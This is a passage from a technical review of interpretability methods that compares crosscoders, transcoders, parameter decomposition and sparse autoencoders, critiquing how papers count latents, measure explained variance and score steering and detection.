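| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

On the raw count, the L1 crosscoder wins by a factor of 24.

### Complete shrinkage

Whenever a latent fires, the L1 crosscoder's loss includes a penalty proportional to the latent's value times the summed lengths of its two directions. Suppose that on some tokens, a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat activation and a vector of length 0.2, in the same direction, to the base activation. If the latent contributes lengths $A$ and $B$ to the two reconstructions, the loss on such a token is

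$$(1-A)^2 + (0.2-B)^2 + \lambda(A+B).$$

The minimum is at $A = 1 - \lambda/2$ and $B = 0.2 - \lambda/2$, or $B = 0$ if that would be negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, $A$ is 0.8 and $B$ is zero. The relative norm is then 1, as if the concept were absent from the base model. The missing 0.2 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

Without the penalty, this latent would have a relative norm of exactly 0.9 and would barely count as chat-only. But the penalty also affects concepts whose strength in the base model is well above the cutoff. With the same $\lambda$, a base strength of 0.35 shrinks to 0.15, which raises the relative norm from 0.83 to 0.91. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the values it keeps, so it doesn't shorten the base direction in this way.

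### Latent decoupling

The other fault can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. Suppose a shared latent fires with a value of 1 and has two directions of length 1, so its penalty is proportional to 2. Two latents could replace it, one with only the chat direction and one with only the base direction. The reconstructions would be the same, and each latent would have a penalty proportional to 1, so the total penalty would be the same too. The L1 loss is therefore equal in both cases, but the split adds one to the chat-only count.

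This is latent decoupling, and it is more likely when the two models use a concept in partly different contexts. Suppose both models represent apology in customer emails, but only the chat model represents it after harmful requests and only the base model represents it in song lyrics. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, one for the emails and one for each model's own context. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, which leaves room in the dictionary for another latent. Its "chat-only" apology latent then also fires on the emails, where the base model represents apology too.

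BatchTopK discourages this because the split solution uses two active latents on every email token instead of one. Since a split concept counts twice toward L0, an L0 of 100 may cover fewer distinct concepts in an L1 crosscoder than in a BatchTopK one.

The Gemma experiment provides direct evidence of decoupling. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60 per cent of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, while others overlapped substantially. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had such a close match among the latents with a relative norm below 0.6.

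### Latent scaling

To detect these faults, Minder and colleagues test whether a latent's chat direction helps to explain the base model's activations. Let $f_i$ be the latent's value on token $i$, $d$ its chat direction and $y_i$ a target vector. They find the factor $\beta$ that brings the latent's contribution closest to the target:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_i d - y_i \rVert^2 = \frac{d \cdot \sum_i f_i\, y_i}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2}.$$

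If the latent is either on or off and $d$ has length one, $\beta$ is the concept's strength in the target multiplied by the fraction of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. For example, a concept with strength 1 that is present on half of the firings gives $\beta = 0.5$.

The method, called latent scaling, fits $\beta$ once for each model and divides the base value by the chat value. It does this with two different targets. For the error ratio, the target is what remains of the activation after subtracting every other latent's contribution. For the reconstruction ratio, it is the crosscoder's own reconstruction. The simplified cases above would give these results, leaving aside any shrinkage in the split latents:

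| Concept | Relative norm | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth strength in base, shrunk to zero | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Equal strength, split into two latents | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absent from base | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The relative norm is the same in all three cases, but the two ratios distinguish them. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

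These cutoffs are a matter of judgement. The method also checks only the chat direction, so a latent can be classified as chat-specific even if the base model represents the same concept in another direction.

### How many latents survive

On Gemma, 2,132 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents (67 per cent) were false by a lenient standard, a ratio above 0.6. Only one of BatchTopK's 134 was. Minder and colleagues also counted the latents below several cutoffs, including BatchTopK latents that the relative norm had not classed as chat-only:

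| Ratios below | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

BatchTopK has more latents than the L1 crosscoder at every cutoff, so the L1 crosscoder's lead on the raw count is spurious. BatchTopK has 23 times as many at a cutoff of 0.2, but only 10 per cent more at 0.8.

On two Llama models, 50 and 58 per cent of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were false, compared with 13 and 12 per cent of BatchTopK's. On two models with narrower fine-tuning, one medical and one for reasoning, nearly all of the L1 crosscoder's 246 and 59 supposedly new latents were false. BatchTopK had no false ones because none of its latents were above the 0.9 cutoff.

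Even with the same loss, the raw count varies widely. An independently trained L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same Gemma models had only 265 chat-only latents. Its dictionary was less than a quarter of the size, and its training text lacked the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Those markers matter because 40 per cent of the chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on them.

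### Closing the gap between base and chat predictions

Latent scaling comes from the same paper as the claim it supports, so an independent check is useful. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If those latents capture what fine-tuning changed, the predictions should move closer to the chat model's. They measured the remaining gap as a KL divergence on 512 conversations.

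With all latents included, both crosscoders closed 59 per cent of the gap over full responses and 78 per cent over tokens two to ten. The two crosscoders therefore captured almost the same amount of the chat model's behaviour, even though their chat-only counts differed 24-fold.

The next test compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norms. For BatchTopK, the half with the higher norms closed 50 per cent of the early gap and the other half only 6 per cent. For L1, the higher half did about as well as the lower half, or worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead picked out a half that nearly matched BatchTopK's higher half, which shows that the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents but that their norms did not identify them.

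Neither crosscoder captures everything that fine-tuning changed. Over full responses, using the chat model's reconstruction error in place of its reconstruction closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents together did.

### The case for the norm

The relative norm takes almost no computation because it needs only the trained weights, whereas latent scaling needs millions of tokens of activations. With BatchTopK, the relative norm also ranks latents well. In the Gemma crosscoder, the absolute value of its correlation was 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. The causal test also supports the ranking.

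The norm cutoff is too strict to use as a count. BatchTopK had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, more than twice the 134 above the cutoff. BatchTopK also favours shared latents during training, because it selects latents by their total contribution to both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model would be selected over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 on one model, even if the chat-only latent is more important for understanding the chat model. They tried selecting latents separately for each model, which produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and did not increase the number that passed latent scaling.

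The norm is harder to trust when the two models have little in common. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares an ordinary small model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It counts 3,226 latents exclusive to the ordinary model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. But its cutoffs are 0.3 and 0.7, so a latent can count as exclusive even if its direction in the other model is 60 per cent as long. The distribution has no clear gaps to guide the choice of cutoffs.

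The "shared" latents were also doubtful. Outside the group that the design forced to be shared, many had unrelated directions in the two models, and some had opposite ones. The norm ignores direction, so it doesn't reflect these differences. The norm also depends on the scale of the activations. If one model's activations were five times as long as the other's, a latent equally important to both would reach the 0.9 cutoff. Minder and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect on Gemma, where the chat model's longer activations shifted the whole distribution towards chat.

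Another approach is to decide in advance which latents are exclusive to each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved 5 per cent of the dictionary, or 6,554 latents, for each model. They chose this number, so it isn't a finding about the models. On artificial data with known concepts, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually produced more false positives. They argue that missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm, which is reasonable for a safety audit.

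*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) objects that many of these reserved latents still represent shared concepts. It instead trains a dictionary on the change in each layer's feed-forward computation, so every latent describes a change by construction. This avoids relying on the norm, but the number of latents again depends largely on the chosen dictionary size.

### Narrow fine-tuning and the Delta-Crosscoder

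Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change activations only slightly, so a crosscoder gains little by representing the change. Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for this situation. It reserves 20 per cent of its latents for shared concepts and trains the rest, $z_{\text{rest}}$, to predict the difference between the two models' activations through an extra loss:

$$\lVert (x^{\text{tuned}} - x^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{base}})\, z_{\text{rest}} \rVert^2.$$

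The training text also includes responses written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to find.

They tested it on ten models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. For each model, they took the three latents with the most lopsided norms and added or subtracted their directions while the model generated text. A method succeeded if it found a latent that controlled the behaviour and fired on relevant text. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 and 400 active latents on four each. (Elsewhere the paper lists five successes for the version with 200.)

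These comparisons do not use latent scaling. All the crosscoders used BatchTopK, so the L1 faults probably don't explain the result. Success at finding a planted behaviour is also more informative than a raw count. But the test measures whether a latent controls behaviour, not whether it is unique to the fine-tuned model. Adding the same directions to the base model often produced the planted behaviour too, so fine-tuning may have strengthened something the base model could already do.

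Kassem and colleagues use a different formula, which divides the length of the tuned direction by the sum of the tuned and base lengths. A base direction one fifth as long as the tuned one scores 0.83 on their scale and 0.9 on Minder and colleagues'. In one of Kassem and colleagues' experiments, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, apparently a percentage. If so, its base direction would be about 90 per cent as long as its tuned one. That would score 0.55 on Minder and colleagues' scale, well inside their "shared" range, so a count with the 0.9 cutoff would have missed the latent that mattered most in the experiment.

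The reported false-positive rates are also misleading. Kassem and colleagues report rates of zero for the Delta-Crosscoder and 60 per cent for the BatchTopK crosscoders, but they count a false positive when a method finds no working latent for a model, which is a miss. In most cases only the top candidate of the Delta-Crosscoder's three affected the behaviour, so many of its candidates were false positives by the usual definition.

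A better check on false alarms was to train the Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a model. All the reserved latents had norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect, so the method did not find differences between the identical copies. A harder test would use two models that differ slightly but have no planted behaviour.

### One explained variance for two models

Crosscoder papers often give a single explained variance for both models, and there are two common ways to combine the separate figures. One is to take their plain average. The other is to pool the errors and variances first, which weights each model by its variance $V$:

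$$\mathrm{EV}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{V_{\text{base}}\,\mathrm{EV}_{\text{base}} + V_{\text{chat}}\,\mathrm{EV}_{\text{chat}}}{V_{\text{base}} + V_{\text{chat}}}.$$

Suppose the chat model's activations have four times the variance of the base model's. One crosscoder explains 60 per cent of the variance in the base model and 90 per cent in the chat model, while another explains 80 and 82 per cent. The first explains more of the pooled variance (84 per cent against 82) but has a lower unweighted average across the two models (75 per cent against 81).

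Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale the activations so that their median length is the same in both models, which keeps either model from dominating the training loss. But activations with equal lengths can still have different variances. If every activation has length 10 and the mean activation has length 8 in one model and zero in the other, the variances are 36 and 100.

The safest course is to report each model separately and average only when the figures are close. Minder and colleagues report them separately. On validation text, BatchTopK explained 88.1 per cent of the variance in the base model and L1 explained 83.6 per cent, a difference of 4.5 points. In the chat model the figures were 87.0 and 84.9 per cent, a difference of 2.1 points. Complete shrinkage would produce this pattern, because it removes contributions from the base reconstruction. But on the training text BatchTopK's leads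 were nearly equal, at 6.6 points for the base model and 6.2 for the chat model, so shrinkage may not be the reason.

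## Sparse autoencoders against transcoders

A transcoder usually predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward block, or MLP, from the block's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) found transcoders at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) went further and advised researchers to move from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders. Its transcoders had latents that were easier to describe than those of SAEs, and the transcoders with an added linear path, which L0 doesn't count, also did less damage to the model's predictions.

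### What the skip path adds

Paulo and colleagues compared an SAE on the MLP's output, a plain transcoder and a skip transcoder. The skip transcoder adds a linear map of the MLP's input $x$, written $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, to the plain one:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

All three minimise the squared error on the same vector, the MLP's output. To score interpretability, a language model described about 500 latents per dictionary, then used the descriptions to judge whole passages (detection) or highlighted tokens (fuzzing).

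The main results cover all three designs only on Pythia-160M:

| Active latents | Score | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| 32 | Detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| 32 | Increase in loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| 64 | Fuzzing | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| 64 | Detection | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| 64 | Increase in loss | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |

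Most of the gain in interpretability comes from reading the MLP's input instead of its output. That change increased the loss, and only adding the skip path brought it below the SAE's. The plain transcoder increased the loss more with 64 active latents than with 32, which suggests a problem with one of those runs.

Explained variance shows the same pattern. Across six layers of Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder tied with the SAE in one layer and trailed it by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points in the other five. The skip transcoder led in all six, by 0.5 to 11.5 points.

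Some of that lead comes from the skip connection, which L0 doesn't count. If a linear map of the input could predict 60 per cent of the variance in an MLP's output, a skip transcoder with no active latents would explain 60 per cent at an L0 of zero. In Pythia-160M, activations have 768 dimensions, so $W_{\text{skip}}$ has $768^2$ parameters, the same number as the encoder rows and decoder directions of 384 latents. A skip transcoder with 32 active latents therefore uses 13 times as many parameters on each token as a plain one with the same L0.

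An SAE can't have a skip path, because it reconstructs its own input, which a linear map could copy exactly. Researchers could make the comparison fair by subtracting the best linear prediction of the MLP's output from the actual output and training both methods on the remainder, or by reporting how much the skip path explains alone. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the skip path with a linear approximation of the MLP, but leave this to future work.

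On Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, the main results compare only the SAE and the skip transcoder. The skip transcoder scored 4 to 11 points higher in fuzzing and raised the loss less in each comparison. Its largest advantage in loss was on Gemma, where it raised the loss by 0.53 per cent and the SAE raised it by 1.60 per cent. But the Gemma SAEs look unusually weak, explaining only 17 to 22 per cent of the variance, compared with 58 to 93 per cent for the Llama SAEs. Something probably went wrong in their training or measurement, so the large gap is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

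Paulo and colleagues suggest replacing SAEs on the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) with transcoders. The paper doesn't test that comparison, in which the two methods have different inputs and targets.

### Why sparse probing may be unfair to transcoders

The two methods were about even on SAEBench's sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents identify a labelled concept. The skip transcoder scored higher on five of six layers of Pythia-160M and four of seven on Llama, while the SAE scored higher on all three Gemma layers with results for both.

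Paulo and colleagues argue that the test suits SAEs better. A dictionary scores higher if it preserves more of the information in an activation, whereas a transcoder needs to capture only the concepts that the MLP uses. If one layer's MLP ignores the sentiment of a passage, a transcoder can describe that MLP accurately without a latent for sentiment, but it would then score low on the sentiment task.

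That is a good reason not to count a low probing score against a transcoder, but there may also be a bias in its favour. The MLP's input carries information from all the earlier layers, while its output holds only what this one MLP adds. The transcoder's latents are therefore computed from a vector that may contain more of the labelled concepts than the output does. This could also affect the fuzzing and detection scores, since latents computed from the input may fire in patterns that are easier to describe from the text. Comparing the transcoder with an SAE trained on the MLP's input would show how much of the transcoder's lead comes from using that input.

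Probing, fuzzing and detection also do not evaluate the decoder directions that latents write. SAEBench's unlearning and concept-erasure tests do involve the decoder, but Paulo and colleagues could not adapt them because the tests assume that the latents contain all the information at a position in the residual stream.

### The same target without a skip path

Two studies from 2026 give both methods the same target and leave out the skip path. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. They took the image MLP and the text MLP at three depths of the network, and for each of these six MLPs they trained three SAEs and three transcoders of identical architecture at increasing sparsity. At matched L0, the transcoders had about the same error as the SAEs or a modestly lower one in all six cases.

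Each curve has only three dictionaries, so a modest lead is weak evidence that transcoders are better. But the result indicates that predicting the output from the input need not reduce accuracy. Mazur and colleagues also gave both designs the number of the current denoising step. Without it, the transcoders for text data had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents. If only one method had received this information, it would have won by far more than either method did in the actual comparison.

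Korznikov and colleagues found a much larger gap in their Sparse Transformer, the small language model whose neurons follow a TopK rule. Each layer of the main version has 8,192 MLP neurons, of which at most 8 are active on a token. Each active neuron adds a known vector to the MLP's output, so researchers can check whether a dictionary contains these vectors. The neurons also seem to be meaningful. With descriptions written by a language model, they scored 0.866 for interpretability, compared with 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same loss.

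They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of one middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active per token. The normalised error was 0.038 for the SAE and 0.010 for the transcoder. To compare the learned directions $r_j$ with the true neuron vectors $u_i$, they used the mean max cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j).$$

The score is the average, over the $N$ neurons, of each neuron's similarity to its most similar latent. The transcoder's decoder scored 0.709 and the SAE's 0.465. Korznikov and colleagues describe the transcoder's score as 52.6 per cent higher, which uses zero as the baseline. But the closest of 8,192 random directions to a given neuron in 256 dimensions would already have a cosine similarity of about 0.24. Measured from 0.24, the transcoder's score is about twice as high as the SAE's.

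The measure allows several neurons to share one best match and does not penalize latents that match nothing. A wider dictionary would also score higher by chance. Giving both methods as many latents as there are neurons removes the effect of width, but neither score shows how many of the learned latents are spurious.

The ranking stayed the same when Korznikov and colleagues varied the sparsity and the selection method. They trained versions with 4 and 16 active latents and versions with BatchTopK and Matryoshka selection, each with three random seeds. The transcoder scored 0.661 to the SAE's 0.378 with 4 active latents, and 0.701 to 0.411 with BatchTopK. The SAE scored no higher than 0.469 in any configuration.

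### Does the testbed favour transcoders?

The Sparse Transformer's MLP has the same form as a TopK transcoder. Both multiply the input by a matrix, keep the largest values and add up the corresponding vectors, so a transcoder could reproduce the layer exactly by copying its weights.

Korznikov and colleagues have two replies. First, the testbed also satisfies the SAE's central assumption, since each output is a sparse sum of vectors from a fixed dictionary, and the SAE's decoder could contain exactly those vectors. Second, the transcoder still outperforms the SAE with 4 or 16 active latents, or with BatchTopK or Matryoshka selection, even though its form then no longer matches the MLP's exactly.

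These replies don't fully answer the objection. The SAE can represent the right decoder, but its encoder has to identify which 8 of 8,192 overlapping vectors were summed in 256 dimensions, and one linear projection per latent may be too crude for this. The transcoder takes the same input vector as the true neurons, and its encoder rows can match theirs under any of the four variations, which change only the rule for choosing among the latents. The result is good evidence that transcoders recover the units of a sparse MLP better than SAEs do, but ordinary language models don't have sparse MLPs.

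Another experiment in their paper could provide a harder test. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons and no TopK rule to imitate the sparse one, and it reached a normalised error of 0.078. Each of its neurons blended roughly 150 of the original ones. Training an SAE and a transcoder on this compressed MLP would remove the match in form, and the original neurons would still serve as an approximate answer key.

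The comparisons suggest that the transcoder's advantage in reconstruction depends on how closely the MLP resembles a transcoder. Without a skip path, the transcoder reconstructed slightly worse than the SAE on Pythia-160M, equally well or slightly better on the image model, and far better on the Sparse Transformer. This would explain why the advantage varies so much, but three different models with different training recipes can't establish it.

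### One latent, many layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up the latents $a^{\ell'}$ from every layer so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

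"L0 per layer" can mean the number of latents that fire in each layer or the number that contribute to each layer's output. Suppose a network has four layers. A set of per-layer transcoders has 16 latents firing in each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder has 12. The cross-layer transcoder's latents also write to every later layer, so it uses 12, 24, 36 and 48 latents for the four outputs, an average of 30.

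| Quantity | Per-layer | Cross-layer | Sparser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents firing in all layers together | 64 | 48 | Cross-layer |
| Latents firing in each layer | 16 | 12 | Cross-layer |
| Latents writing to an average layer | 16 | 30 | Per-layer |
| Decoder directions in use | 64 | 120 | Per-layer |

A cross-layer transcoder's L0 is not on the same scale as an SAE's, because it totals the active latents across layers. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model had an L0 of 88, spread over 17 layers with MLPs. That is about five new latents per layer, though all 88 can write to the last one. The total is a reasonable count for someone who has to read every active latent on a token. The number of latents writing to a layer is more relevant for judging how many pieces make up that layer's MLP output.

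Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with 10 million latents each, using them to draw graphs of how the latents active on a prompt influence one another and the output. The completeness score, the share of important influences in the graph that come from latents rather than reconstruction errors, was 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer ones. The replacement score, the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error, was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the per-layer ones. The average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one.

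The near-tie is consistent with the large gap in replacement scores. If a path keeps 80 per cent of the influence at each step, it keeps $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ after 2.3 steps. At 78 per cent, it keeps $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ after 3.7 steps. This rough calculation comes close to both replacement scores, so most of the cross-layer advantage seems to come from shorter paths.

The shorter paths in a cross-layer transcoder's graph come from its design and may not reflect how the model computes. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in the first layer, making the graph easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that the per-layer graph also showed the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another, and if the model does this, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.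 *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known circuit, where the cross-layer transcoder rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this, because a chain of two latents adds two to the total L0, while one early latent that writes to both layers adds only one.

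The two kinds of transcoder had closer results on a more direct test of faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and each replacement model in the same way, then compared how the effects spread. The directions of the effects matched those in the original model about equally well for both kinds. The per-layer version had lower error one layer after the perturbation, but its errors built up slightly faster over several layers.

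Transcoders with equal numbers of latents can also differ in size. For a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders, or roughly nine times as many when L is 18. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders do better than per-layer ones on some metrics and about the same on others. In a joint post by several interpretability groups, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues (2025) report that on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores even at equal parameter counts, though per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. On an image classifier, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two types behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLPs.

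The joint post also tested skip transcoders, and two of the three researchers behind the original skip transcoder paper took part in the experiments. On GPT-2, the skip path again lowered reconstruction error at a given L0, but it generally did not improve the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues explain that reconstruction error reflects everything the skip path predicts, including what it passes on from errors in earlier layers, while the replacement score counts only the part that comes from earlier latents. Skip transcoders seemed to have some advantage on a Llama model, though their replacement score was still lower at a given reconstruction error. The skip path's lower reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that it helps with tracing circuits.

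### Counting pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each is the product of two vectors, one that reads from the matrix's input and one that writes to its output. A second network estimates which subcomponents are necessary on each token. The decomposition is trained so that the rest can be switched off, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's predictions much. Some of the combinations are chosen adversarially to change the predictions as much as possible.

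A subcomponent closely resembles a transcoder latent, which also has a reading and a writing vector. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be recast as a form of parameter decomposition in which the encoder determines both whether a piece is active and how strongly. But "active" usually means different things in the two fields. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an earlier decomposition method, stresses that a parameter component is active if it has a causal influence downstream. A transcoder latent is active whenever it passes its own threshold, even if it has no effect on later layers.

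The pieces also differ in size. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers, activations with 768 dimensions, and MLPs with 3,072 neurons and two weight matrices each:

| Unit | What it covers | Numbers per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder latent | one whole MLP | 1,536 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latent | one to four MLPs | 1,536 to 3,840 |
| Subcomponent | one of an MLP's two matrices | 3,840 |

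Ten active subcomponents per matrix make 20 per MLP, which contain as many parameters as 50 per-layer latents. The decomposition would therefore have an L0 of 10, 20 or 50, depending on the unit. Bushnaq and colleagues dealt with this by plotting their results against active pieces per module, active pieces per MLP reconstruction, and total active parameters. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the increase in loss. Their method did better than both kinds of transcoder under all three counts.

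However, the training objectives differed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their decomposition to preserve the model's final predictions, which is close to what the test measures, while the transcoders had learned to reproduce each MLP's output separately. In an appendix, they retrained the transcoders to preserve the predictions too, in three ways. With clean inputs, each transcoder reads the original model's activations. With propagated errors, it reads the activations that the earlier transcoders have altered. The third way, used only for per-layer transcoders, replaces one MLP at a time and leaves the rest of the model intact. The table gives the increase in loss for the first two ways, with the best result where a transcoder was tested as it was trained:

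| Method | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with propagated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, trained with clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer, trained with propagated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition no longer performs best at every sparsity. Its remaining advantage is stability, since the transcoders in the table do badly on the test they were not trained for. Those trained one at a time degraded less, raising the loss by only 0.13 to 0.19 when tested singly and by 0.56 to 0.99 with all four in place. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that the transcoders learned to compensate for one pattern of errors instead of imitating the MLPs. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because, by their own account, training with many random and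 adversarial combinations exposes the decomposition to situations resembling both tests. Using a transcoder trained on a mixture of clean and altered inputs would make the comparison fairer.

They also claim that the decomposition avoids feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. When they increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use (active at least once per million tokens) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders used nearly all their latents. Elsewhere they count 9,972 live subcomponents in the main decomposition, but that count uses a minimum average importance, which may explain the difference. The flat count is still good evidence against feature splitting, because they used the same definition at every size.

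Their second test is less convincing. They counted how many pieces in a small dictionary had more than one match in a large one, where a match is a cosine similarity above 0.5 between writing vectors. For the per-layer transcoders 57.0 per cent did, and for the decomposition 2.7 per cent. But the decomposition's pieces match poorly even between two runs of the same size with different random seeds, where the mean max cosine similarity of their writing vectors was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Many of the decomposition's pieces probably have no match at all, so few could have two, whether or not the method splits features.

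## Sparse autoencoders against supervised methods and random baselines

L0, dead latents and explained variance don't apply to a prompt or to a single direction computed from labelled examples. Researchers can therefore compare SAEs with these methods only by scores on a shared task, which avoids most of the mismatched definitions in earlier comparisons. But a supervised method produces one direction for the requested concept, while an SAE has thousands of latents, so researchers have to choose which latent represents the concept.

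### AxBench's two tasks

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several supervised methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represents it. GPT-4o mini wrote responses containing each concept, and ordinary responses from the Gemma models were the negative examples. Each supervised method had up to 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them positive.

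The detection task is to recognise the concept in new passages. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the passages without the concept use a related word in another sense, such as "bank" in "river bank" when the concept is banking.

The steering task is to make the model bring up the concept while it follows an unrelated instruction. For an SAE, this means adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activations. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

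$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions per concept, using five instructions to choose the strength and the other five for the score.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
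| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent matched by labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on inputs without the concept from the average on inputs with it, beat the SAE on both tasks. In steering, it won on only 59 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half, so its lead was less consistent than one would expect from the average scores.

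The SAE's low detection score came mostly from the choice of latent. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the latent that best separated positive from negative passages, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the supervised methods. But a classifier that only counted words, without access to the model's activations, scored 0.914, so a high detection score on this data is weak evidence that a method has found something in the model.

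The labels did not help the SAE with steering. The linear probe's performance also differed between the tasks: it was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that distinguishes activations with a concept from those without it does not necessarily produce the concept when added to activations.

### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

Neuronpedia's descriptions are based on the text that activates a latent, which may differ from the text that the latent makes the model produce. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure the two separately. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix and take the 20 tokens the latent promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are among these 20.

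For the output score, they strongly amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest as the next word. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they compute

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

and subtract the same quantity without the amplification. The score takes one or two runs of the model and no labelled data.

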